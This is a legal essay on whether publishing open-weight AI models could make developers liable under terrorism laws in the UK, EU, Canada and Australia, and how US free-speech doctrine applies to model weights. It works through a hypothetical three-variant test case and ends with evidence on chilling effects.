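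Section 58 prohibits collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. The courts have limited it to information that, by its nature, is designed to give practical help with terrorism, so a train timetable does not qualify even if a bomber could use one. Hall sees no reason why a model specially adapted for planning attacks should not count as such information, even though the user has to ask it questions to get the information. He compares it to an electronic key that unlocks useful documents.

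Hall thought it might be hard to prove that someone possessed a whole model, since most people use models online without holding a local copy. Open weights remove this difficulty because the user has the whole model on his computer. An ordinary model would still fall outside section 58, and a model whose safeguards somebody had removed for every subject probably would too. A model trained on bomb manuals for attackers to use would probably fall within it, and both its maker and anyone who downloaded it could be guilty.

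The section 58 offence may cause more trouble for people who test models than for people who publish them. A tester who gets a model to write instructions for a bomb, and saves the result, possesses a record of the kind the section covers. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and since 2019 the law has expressly listed journalism and academic research as examples. It does not list safety testing by a company, though a court would very probably accept that too.

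The Terrorism Act 2006 prohibits spreading terrorist publications, including through a service that lets other people obtain them. Hall concludes that the ban does not reach developers, because it concerns existing publications, while a model produces new ones. Under the act, a publication must also contain something to read, hear or look at, and a model's weights produce nothing of that sort until someone runs them. An extremist who uses a model to write a pamphlet can still commit the offence by distributing it.

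### Hall's gaps, and an offence that names the tool

Hall thinks existing law copes well with people who build AI tools for attackers. A developer who builds such a tool intending to help someone commit terrorism is guilty of preparing terrorist acts, even if no attack follows, and faces a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. He finds the law much weaker on propaganda and on chatbots that radicalise their users. *GenAI Could Be Weaponised by Extremists, Warns UK Watchdog* (Quinn) describes an experiment in which Hall created an "Osama bin Laden" chatbot on Character.AI without breaking any law.

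Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007 also contains a general offence of encouraging or assisting crime. It can apply to someone who believes that a crime will be committed and that their act will assist it. In theory, a developer could commit this offence if it believed that someone would use its model to collect information in breach of section 58. Hall thinks this belief would be hard to prove unless the developer had specially adapted the model. The developer could also argue that publishing a useful general-purpose model was reasonable, which is a defence under the act.

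Hall also considers a developer that learns that its model is being misused and does nothing. English law sometimes requires people to deal with a danger they created. In *R v Miller* (1982), a man fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress on fire and moved to another room, and the courts held him guilty of arson. A prosecutor could argue that a developer likewise has to deal with a dangerous model. He finds it "highly doubtful" that the duty extends this far, because no court has applied it to software that helps people produce text.

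To fill the gaps, Hall suggests considering an offence that would cover anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a tool, even without a link to a particular user. He bases this on the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits supplying a program in the belief that someone is likely to use it for hacking. That wording already fits some open-weight models closely, particularly those that are good at finding software vulnerabilities. Guidance tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses, which should protect most developers.

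Hall is cautious about copying this wording into terrorism law. English law can treat someone who is virtually certain of a result as intending it, and the maker of a popular model or a word processor may be virtually certain that somebody will use it to produce terrorist content. He would therefore limit the offence to models specially designed for that purpose. But he thinks such a design would be hard to prove, and he would prefer an offence covering models designed to stir up racial, religious or similar hatred.

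The government took the tool-based approach to AI models that produce sexual images of children. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed to criminalise making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply such an image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The wording covers programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating the images, so it would not matter whether weights are property or instruction. It would cover a version of a general image model that somebody had trained on abuse images and shared, but not the general model itself. Ministers later proposed allowing authorised bodies to test models for this ability, because testers might otherwise break the law.

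An equivalent offence for terrorism would probably not cover the original developer in the test case. It might not cover the stranger who altered the model either, unless he adapted it for terrorism rather than to answer any question. It would also be harder to draft, because abuse images are illegal in themselves, whereas an answer about fertiliser or detonators may be useful to a farmer or a quarry engineer.

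Hall's view that the law on attacks is adequate rests partly on older evidence. He knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack, involving Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism's tracker listed more than 30 cases of AI assisting violence. Hall also thought that worries about surveillance might deter terrorists from using AI until offline models became readily available, and they now are. The new evidence strengthens the case for dealing with specially adapted models, but it does little to answer his objection to blaming the makers of general models.

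### The European Union

The EU's 2017 directive on combating terrorism sets minimum standards for criminal law in the member states it binds. It covers instruction in making or using explosives and other weapons, but only if the instructor gives it for the purpose of committing or contributing to terrorism and knows that someone intends to use the skills that way. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model has no such aim, and even the staff in the third variant were only teaching people to run software.

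The directive's offence of participating in a terrorist group is more relevant to the staff. It covers supplying the group with information or material resources, if the supplier knows this will contribute to the group's criminal activities. Staff who knew which organisation they were helping might well be guilty, though they could argue that they expected the members to use the model for something lawful. An American prosecutor would not need to rebut that argument under section 2339B. A company can also be liable if poor supervision by its leaders allowed an employee to commit the offence for the company's benefit.

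Member states can go further than the directive. German law prohibits making certain instructions for serious political violence available in circumstances likely to encourage such violence, even if the distributor does not want an attack. A Telegram channel full of calls for bombings might encourage one, but a mainstream download page for a general-purpose model hardly would. In France, the Lafarge convictions show that courts will punish a company for knowingly paying terrorist groups, even for commercial reasons.

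The EU also freezes the assets of listed terrorists and forbids anyone to make money or "economic resources" available to them, directly or indirectly. An economic resource is an asset the recipient could use to obtain money, goods or services. In a 2011 case about Iran, the EU's Court of Justice treated an industrial furnace as one because it could be used to make missile components. A prosecutor could argue that a model is similar because a group can use it to write software or run frauds. The developer could answer that a file already free to everyone is not much of an asset.

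Unlike the American rules, these freezing rules have no general exemption for publications, so a European developer would have to rely on other arguments, such as the EU's protection of free expression. But several of the EU's freezing regulations excuse people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them. That should protect the company in the first variant, which had no reason to suspect this group. A company that has received a credible warning gets much less protection.

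### Canada

In Canada, knowingly facilitating a terrorist activity is a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. A person can be guilty even if he does not know which attack he is facilitating, or if no one had planned a particular attack at the time. But he must know that he is facilitating terrorism. The company in the first variant knew only that some users might be malicious, which is probably not enough.

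The leading Canadian case involved Momin Khawaja, an Ottawa software developer who built a remote device for setting off bombs and offered other help to a group planning attacks in Britain. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his convictions and life sentence in 2012. It also limited the separate offence of participating in a terrorist group to conduct that a reasonable person would see as capable of materially enhancing the group's abilities. Khawaja built his device for people whose violent aims he shared, so his case gives little guidance on how the law would treat a company that publishes a general-purpose model.

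Another Canadian offence covers making property available while knowing that a terrorist group will use or benefit from it. This is closer to the American law, because the group does not have to use the property for an attack. Canadian courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so managers who thought a warning was probably true and deliberately avoided checking it could be at risk of prosecution. Staff who sent files to members of the group would be at greater risk. Canada also lets victims sue a person who caused their loss by committing one of its terrorism offences, so the families in the test case could have a claim for damages.

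### Australia

Australia makes it an offence to intentionally provide a terrorist organisation with support or resources that would help it engage in, prepare or foster terrorism. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the supplier knows that the organisation is terrorist, and 15 years if they are reckless about it. A supplier is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk that the organisation is terrorist and taking that risk is unjustifiable in the circumstances they know.

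The recklessness rule matters most when a company deals with a customer directly. An employee who suspects that a customer belongs to a banned group but still helps him install a model may be guilty, even without being sure. The rule has much less effect on a company that publishes weights, because it concerns only whether the company was aware of what kind of organisation it was supporting. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intentionally provided support *to* that organisation, and a public release makes that difficult for the same reasons as in the United States.

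Australia's offence of financing terrorism may be a bigger threat to publishers. It covers anyone who provides funds while reckless about whether they will be used to facilitate a terrorist act, and the maximum sentence is life. The law defines funds to include property and assets of every kind, even intangible ones. No publicly known prosecution has applied the offence to software, and the word "financing" suggests that Parliament was thinking of money and things that can be exchanged for it. If a court accepted that weights were an asset, the case would depend on whether publishing them was an unjustifiable risk.

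The company in the first variant could point to the model's lawful uses and to tests showing that it gave less help than an expert would. After the warning, the company would need a much better explanation for releasing an update without first investigating. In the third variant, the same offence could apply to staff who sent files to the group if they were aware of a substantial risk that the group would use them for terrorism.

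The table gives the likely result for each variant of the test case.

| Country and offence | Act | Mental element | First variant | Second variant | Third variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, property (sections 15 and 17) | Making property available, or joining an arrangement that does | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect terrorist use | Conviction unlikely, though the words are wide | Conviction possible | Staff probably guilty |
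| UK, weapons instruction (section 54) | Making instruction available | Defence if the purpose was wholly unconnected with terrorism | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| UK, useful information (section 58) | Collecting or possessing information designed to help terrorists | Knowledge of the kind of information, without reasonable excuse | Not guilty unless the company specially adapted the model | Same | Same |
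| UK, terrorist publications (2006 Act) | Spreading a publication | Intent or recklessness about its effect | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| EU, training | Giving weapons or similar instruction | Terrorist purpose, and knowledge of the intended use | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| EU, participation in a group | Supplying information or resources | Knowledge of contributing to the group's crimes | Not guilty | Conviction unlikely | Conviction possible |
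| Canada, facilitation | Helping terrorist activity | Knowledge, but not of a particular attack | Not guilty | Conviction unlikely | Conviction possible |
| Canada, property | Making property available | Knowledge that a terrorist group will use or benefit from it | Conviction very unlikely | Conviction possible | Staff probably guilty if they sent files |
| Australia, support | Intentionally supporting an organisation | Knowledge or recklessness that it is terrorist | Conviction very unlikely | Conviction unlikely | Staff probably guilty |
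| Australia, financing | Providing funds, perhaps including weights | Recklessness about terrorist use | Conviction unlikely | Conviction possible | Conviction possible if they sent files |

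## Does free speech protect the release?

The US First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech without a good reason, probably gives open-weight developers some protection. How much is uncertain, because no court is publicly known to have decided whether publishing weights is speech. Judges have protected source code that programmers read, but they are more reluctant to protect software that people only run, which weights more closely resemble. The First Amendment would help a developer most against a law requiring official permission to publish, or against a negligence suit. It would do almost nothing for a company that had knowingly helped a designated group in person.

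### Encryption and source code

For most of its history, cryptography was used mainly by governments and armies. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, but by the 1990s an ordinary computer could encrypt a message so well that the agencies could not read it. The State Department therefore listed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, and required a licence to export it. One senior official warned that encryption could hide the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers, in a statement quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, 1999).

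A programmer who put encryption software on a public website counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, was under criminal investigation for about three years after copies spread abroad. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Like an open-weight developer today, he had given away a general-purpose program that he could not take back.

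Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, two computer programs and plain English instructions. Before publishing them, he asked the State Department for permission. It told him that he needed a licence for all of them, and reversed its decision on the paper only after he sued. In 1996 President Clinton moved regulation of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Under its rules, exporting a printed book of source code did not require a licence, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk did.

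In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely and check each other's work. The court did not decide whether object code, the instructions a computer follows after another program translates the source code, was speech.

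Fletcher also found the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning the government controlled speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They normally had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and no court could review the final decision. Fletcher thought such wide discretion would lead people to censor themselves, even if officials never abused it. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, saw encryption code mainly as a tool for building a machine.

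The victory did not last as a precedent, because Hug's order (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit called source code "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming". It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The judges thought that what the programs could do mattered later, when a court decides whether the government has a good enough reason for its restriction. They sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

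The courts chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

The developer of a harmful program can convince a court that the code is speech and still lose. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that both were speech because a skilled programmer could learn something from either. It still upheld an order to take the program down, because Congress had banned such tools for what they made a computer do, not for the information they conveyed to programmers.

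### Files that print guns

In 2012, Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began publishing files that let people make gun parts at home. One set was for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. The State Department told the company that posting the files might be an unlicensed export of military technical data. The company took the files down and sued.

In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the State Department's rules while a case about 3D-printed gun files continued. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech, despite the headline of Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules*. They compared the harm each side might suffer during the lawsuit, and feared that the harm to national security could be permanent. The government could easily make the same argument about model weights, because a developer delayed by a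 few months can still publish, but the government cannot recover copies that have already been downloaded.

The federal government settled with the company in 2018, but New Jersey's attorney general threatened it with legal action that summer, and the state then made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people there. After a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for the state on 12 February 2026. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code. But a person who claims its protection must first show that the use of the code that the law restricts communicates ideas. Judges should consider:

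- what kind of code it is, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to explain why an act isn't speech just because it can communicate something. Robbing a bank is a very good way to teach someone how to do it, but that doesn't make robbery speech. She rejected the comparison between code and musical scores because a score only leads to music, which is expression, while code can do things that express nothing. Ransomware developers, for example, have no general right to distribute their programs.

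Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed types of files without explaining what they did or what ideas they conveyed. The trial court had offered it a chance to add this, and it refused, so the appeals court never decided whether the gun files were speech or whether New Jersey had a good enough reason to restrict them.

The ghost gun ruling mostly hurts developers of open-weight models, because they would have to prove that a file of numbers communicates ideas before a court asked the government to justify the restriction. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, which is true for companies whose software plainly expresses something.

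The Supreme Court may change this. In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked it to take the case, arguing that the Third Circuit put the question about function at the wrong stage and contradicted *Junger*. The company also complains that it would now need something like expert evidence just to get its case started. A federal trial court in Florida had adopted the Third Circuit's approach within two weeks of the ruling. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first declined to respond, the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case. It could take the case only to settle the dispute between the Texas and New Jersey courts, which would leave the law on code unchanged.

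### Are weights speech?

Weights do badly on Krause's list because they are numbers that a machine reads, and people mostly use them by running them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches the same conclusion from the older cases. He compares a few lines of source code for a toy model with the model's weights. He points out that anyone who knows a little of the Python programming language can follow the code, but even an expert cannot read the weights and has to run the model or use elaborate computer analysis to learn anything from them.

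He also answers the argument that publishing weights teaches people about the model. Kerr had pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart. If that made the lock speech, everything would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

Others broadly agree. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) describe distributing weights as conduct rather than speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not the weights. This would let the government restrict weights while leaving research papers and training code alone. Terrorists would have little use for the papers, since they could not afford to train a large model.

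In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued the opposite in a comment to NTIA signed by several academics. They warned that controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers use computers to study weights. They look for the parts of a model that respond to particular ideas, alter them, and share the result so that others can check it. Astronomers also need computers to interpret raw data from a radio telescope, but few people would say that publishing the data communicates nothing.

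Blackman, who represents Defense Distributed, argues in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the First Amendment protects data generally. He relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information is speech. Krause read that case much more narrowly. The justices were willing to assume that doctors' prescribing records were a mere commodity, and they struck down Vermont's law because it suppressed a marketing message that the state disliked.

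The developer has a better argument, which does not depend on the claim that people read weights. Corley's program unlocked discs, and a gun file helps to make a gun, but a language model produces sentences for people to read. If it is a machine, it resembles a printing press, and the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink because it burdened the press, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech.

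Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. He notes that the government could not ban a video game, even though the object code is not itself protected. But he thinks that restricting weights rarely stops people from using AI, because most people use hosted chatbots. His reply works for someone who wants help with a letter, but it is weaker for a journalist who doesn't want a company to see her notes, or for anyone who wants to write about something that the hosted services refuse to discuss.

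The comparison with a press also raises the question of who is speaking when a model answers. Several scholars believe the First Amendment protects a model's answers, but they disagree about whether the speaker is the company that made it, the person using it, or the model itself. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that no one with constitutional rights is speaking. He says developers design models to say almost anything, including things the developers have never thought of and would disagree with, and he compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. Users, he adds, ask questions because they want something other than their own thoughts.

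Salib concludes that the First Amendment still gives some protection when people read a model's output or use a model as a tool for their own writing, though less than it gives a speech or a newspaper. Americans have a right to listen to speakers who lack rights themselves, such as foreigners abroad.

### What the government would have to show

These views lead to different legal tests. The table shows what each view would mean for a law that required a licence before anyone could publish a powerful model's weights.

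| View of the release | Who supports it | What the government must show | Would a licence law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights are a machine, and publishing them is conduct | Rozenshtein; Trevino and Nikolich | A rational reason | Almost certainly |
| A model's answers are unprotected speech that Americans may want to hear | Salib | A legitimate and genuine reason | Very probably |
| Weights are a tool for speech, or are code that the law restricts for what it does | Salib, as an alternative; the courts in *Junger* and *Corley*, by analogy | An important interest, and a rule that is not much broader than necessary (intermediate scrutiny) | Possibly, with careful drafting |
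| Weights or answers are protected speech, and the law depends on their subject | Scholars who treat answers as the speech of developers or users | A compelling interest, and a narrowly drawn rule (strict scrutiny) | Only if it covers narrow and severe dangers |

The wording of the law would also matter, because courts apply strict scrutiny, which laws usually fail, to laws that single out speech by its subject. The short-lived 2025 rule on closed weights depended on how much computation had gone into training, which has nothing to do with subject. A rule for models that can explain how to make a bomb would look more like a restriction on a subject. Mark and Scher think a court could well see safety tests for biological weapons in the same way, because officials would be judging text. A rule based on dangerous abilities might therefore face strict scrutiny even though it would interfere less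 with harmless models, but its narrowness would help it pass.

A licensing law that restricts speech must meet further conditions. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They expect a well-designed approval system for AI models to meet them. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which gave no standards or reasons, would have met almost none of them.

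A developer might be able to use these conditions even if weights are not speech. Fletcher relied on *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), in which a city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put their vending boxes on the pavement. A metal box isn't speech, but the Supreme Court objected to the mayor's unlimited discretion because he could use it to punish newspapers that criticised him. Fletcher concluded that the conditions apply to a licensing system if it is connected closely enough with expression to create a real risk of censorship. An official who can decide which language models the public may download could favour models whose political answers he likes, so the connection seems close enough. This is the most promising constitutional argument against an open-ended licence for weights.

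The free-speech argument against requiring permission to publish would not invalidate the terrorism laws, because they require no such permission. They punish particular kinds of help after it has been given.

Foreign laboratories are in a weaker position. The First Amendment does not protect a Chinese company that publishes from Beijing, but Americans who want to download its model could sue in their own right. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Courts would still be sympathetic to any national security claim the government made. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but found the government's reasons sufficient under intermediate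 scrutiny.

### Dangerous publications

Even if a court treated weights as speech, a government or a victim might argue that they belonged to one of the few kinds of speech that the law can punish. The best-known test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if he intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

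An open-weight developer would easily pass this test. It urges nobody to commit a crime, and in the test case the bombing came fourteen months after the release. But *Brandenburg* concerned a man who urged violence. A bomb manual that urges nobody to act may be more dangerous than a furious speech, and judges have treated manuals differently.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish.

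Such orders are extremely rare. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that courts could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The judge in Wisconsin thought that a recipe for a hydrogen bomb met this standard, since it could help another country build one. After about six months a different newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped its case before the appeal court ruled.

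The precedent is therefore weak, and Mark and Scher doubt that courts would accept speculation about AI as a basis for similar orders. A judge asked to stop a release would also have less direct evidence of danger than the judge in Wisconsin, who could read the article and hear from experts which passages were dangerous. Nobody can read a model from beginning to end, so experts could only test it with many questions and describe the results. However, the government might find it easier to justify an order against a model that reliably explained how to make a nerve agent than one against Morland's article, which a reader could not have used to build a bomb without a large industrial programme.

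In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman in Maryland, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry in order to inherit money from a medical settlement. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, and the case reached the Fourth Circuit.

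Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever the publisher intended, so it conceded, for that purpose, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire and that the book had helped Perry. The trial judge applied *Brandenburg* and dismissed the case, but the Fourth Circuit reinstated it in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). The judges reasoned that people have no constitutional right to help a murderer on purpose just because the help consists of words. The publisher's insurer settled before trial, and Paladin stopped selling the book.

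The decision is less threatening to AI developers than it sounds, because none of them would make Paladin's concession. However, the judges also thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without it, from the book's detailed instructions, its encouragement of killing and Paladin's marketing. By contrast, they suggested that the First Amendment may prevent liability altogether when a publisher merely foresees that someone may misuse lawful information.

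Congress had been debating a ban on bomb-making instructions since the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, and passed one in 1999. The law, section 842(p) of title 18, covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about it "by any means". The maximum sentence is 20 years. It contains two offences:

- teaching or distributing the information with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
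- teaching or distributing the information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime

The second offence is especially important for open weights because it requires a developer to know the intentions of the particular person who receives the information. Being nearly certain that some user has violent plans is not enough. The law on material support is more open to argument on this point.

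Prosecutors have used the law mostly against people who spoke directly to others about bombs. Jarrett Smith, an American soldier, told an undercover FBI agent how to build one, and a judge sentenced him to 30 months in 2020. But a jury could not agree on whether Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist, was guilty. After he gave a public talk in San Diego in 2003, an audience member asked how he had made a firebomb, and he explained. He later pleaded guilty and went to prison for about a year. A developer's lawyer would point out that the jury could not agree even though Coronado had a record of arson and had answered the question himself.

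### Instructions that exist only on request

The book *Hit Man* already contained its instructions when it was shipped, whereas a model produces them only on request and may give a bomber detailed help one day and refuse the next. None of the older cases involved anything that works this way.

A prosecutor could argue that publishing the weights still distributes information about explosives, just as publishing a manual in a compressed file would, and that the words "by any means" are broad. The developer could reply that a compressed file gives every reader the same text, while a model may combine a chemistry lesson, a safety warning and guesses into something that nobody has written before. The prosecutor's argument is stronger for a model that repeats a known manual almost word for word than for one that generates a new answer.

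Salib's theory would help both prosecutors and developers. If nobody with rights is speaking when a model explains how to make a detonator, the developer cannot claim the explanation as its own protected speech. But it also becomes harder to argue that the developer taught anyone anything. A prosecutor could avoid this problem by relying on the word "distribute", because people can distribute information they did not write.

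The developer's knowledge will usually matter more than these questions. Paladin could read its manuscript before printing it, whereas a developer knows its model only from tests. In the test case, the results on explosives would make it hard for the company to claim surprise, but they would not prove that it wanted anyone to build a bomb. If the company had trained its model to refuse to help with bombs, that would be good evidence that it did not want this, even though it knew that strangers could undo the training.

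The position is different for someone who fine-tunes a model on bomb manuals, gives it a name that fits that use and advertises it to would-be attackers. He has made something much like *Hit Man*, and a jury could infer his intent from the training material and the advertisements. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on every subject and says he dislikes censorship falls between that person and the original developer. Because his model will write a violent novel as readily as a bomb recipe, prosecutors would probably need messages or other evidence of what he wanted people to do with it.

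In a negligence suit, the court would have to decide whether a model is more like a book or a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable. Courts had held makers of aeronautical charts liable for errors, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished the charts from the book because pilots use them as a technical tool, like a compass. Krause cites the same distinction. A model's answer is more like the mushroom book, since a person reads it and decides whether to believe it. A court that looked only at the weights might find them more like a chart.

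*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) offers one way to divide the cases. The Second Circuit denied protection to a trading program whose buy and sell instructions customers were supposed to follow exactly, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". Someone who asks a language model about explosives, by contrast, has to read the answer, judge it and act on it. The free speech argument is much weaker when a model works as an agent and attacks a computer network by itself, because there may be no reader.

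### Free speech and the test case

In the first variant, the company did not incite anyone and did not know any particular person's plans, so it is not guilty under section 842(p). It would have little need for a First Amendment defence against the other criminal charges, which would fail for lack of knowledge. The defence would be most useful if victims sued for negligence. The company could cite *Rice* to argue that a publisher is not liable just because it can foresee misuse. That argument would depend on the court accepting that weights, or the answers they produce, are speech. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the company would have to prove this with detailed evidence, and might well fail.

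In the second variant, the result depends on what the warning said. A warning that the group was translating propaganda would not bring the company within section 842(p). The legal risk would be far greater if the warning said that a named member was using the model to design a bomb, because the company would then know what a particular recipient intended. It could still argue that it had released the update to the public, not to him in particular, and that the update had nothing to do with explosives. The second argument would be a good defence if the update only made the model faster.

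The government might also rely on *Humanitarian Law Project*. In that case, the Supreme Court accepted that the planned lessons for designated groups were speech and applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny, but the government still won. Mark and Scher think the reasoning extends to open releases, partly because the government did not have to show that an attack was imminent.

They are right about the government's interest but underrate how narrow the decision was. It covered only help that people coordinate with a group or give at its direction, and the Court expressly declined to say that Congress could forbid independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists. If weights are speech, releasing them to the whole world is much closer to independent speech, so the decision does little to support the government in the first two variants. If a court decides that weights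 are not speech, the developer loses this protection and would have to rely on the wording of the material-support law.

In the third variant, staff knowingly gave members of the group technical advice. Free speech would not protect them, even though their emails, written in ordinary English from one person to another, are more obviously speech than any file of weights. *Humanitarian Law Project* covers this kind of direct, knowing help, and the Seventh Circuit has applied it to Osadzinski's software lessons. The staff could go to prison for material support, although Section 842(p) would probably not apply, because they explained how to install a program and knew nothing about a bomb.

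## How might these laws change what developers publish?

Terrorism, sanctions and export-control laws give developers strong reasons to refuse a terrorist group's request for help and to look into credible warnings. They give much weaker reasons to withhold a model from everybody, because a court would probably not punish an ordinary release. But vague laws with frightening penalties can make people give up lawful activity, which lawyers call a chilling effect. No published study appears to have measured this effect among open-weight developers. The closest evidence concerns encyclopedia readers, aid workers, banks and cryptocurrency users, and it suggests that the companies a developer relies on may be deterred before the developer is.

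### Which releases should the law stop?

These laws are meant to deter some conduct. In the third variant of the test case, staff helped members of a terrorist group run a model. If fear of prison had stopped them, section 2339B would have worked as intended. The same is true if a manager suspends downloads after a credible warning because she doesn't want to explain to a jury why she did nothing.

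Suppose a university team in Nigeria trains a small model to translate medical advice into Hausa, but keeps it private because its lawyer cannot rule out that Boko Haram will download it. Nurses would lose a useful tool without any effect on Boko Haram, whose units already use better chatbots.

How strongly fear of these laws deters a release doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A university has legal advice and a reputation to protect, so it abandons a release early. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model and posts it under a false name may not know which laws apply. If developers began to withhold more models, that would be poor evidence of safety unless somebody also checked which models were being withheld.

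### Readers and aid workers

In June 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jon Penney (2016) tested whether the news had discouraged people from reading about terrorism. He found 48 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He then fitted separate trend lines to the articles' monthly views before and after the news, using data from January 2012 to August 2014, and measured the gap between the lines.

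Views dropped immediately by about 995,000 a month, more than 30 percent of the May total. Part of the drop had causes other than fear. Fighting in Gaza had twice sent many readers to the article on Hamas, and without that article the drop was just under 25 percent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 percent, so Penney treats roughly 10 percentage points as unexplained by general traffic. The longer trend also reversed. Excluding the Hamas article, views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month.

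*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the Signpost, praised the method but noted that the counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That move could explain a slow decline, but less easily a sudden drop. The earlier research that Penney reviews is mixed. One study found a 5 percent fall in sensitive Google searches after the same news, while another found that changes in behaviour faded quickly.

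Reading these articles was legal throughout, so Penney's results suggest that people will give up a lawful activity even when nobody has threatened to prosecute them for it. But the readers he studied feared surveillance, while developers fear lawsuits. The study may be better evidence about demand for open weights than about supply, because someone who worries that the police will see their questions to a chatbot has a reason to download a model instead.

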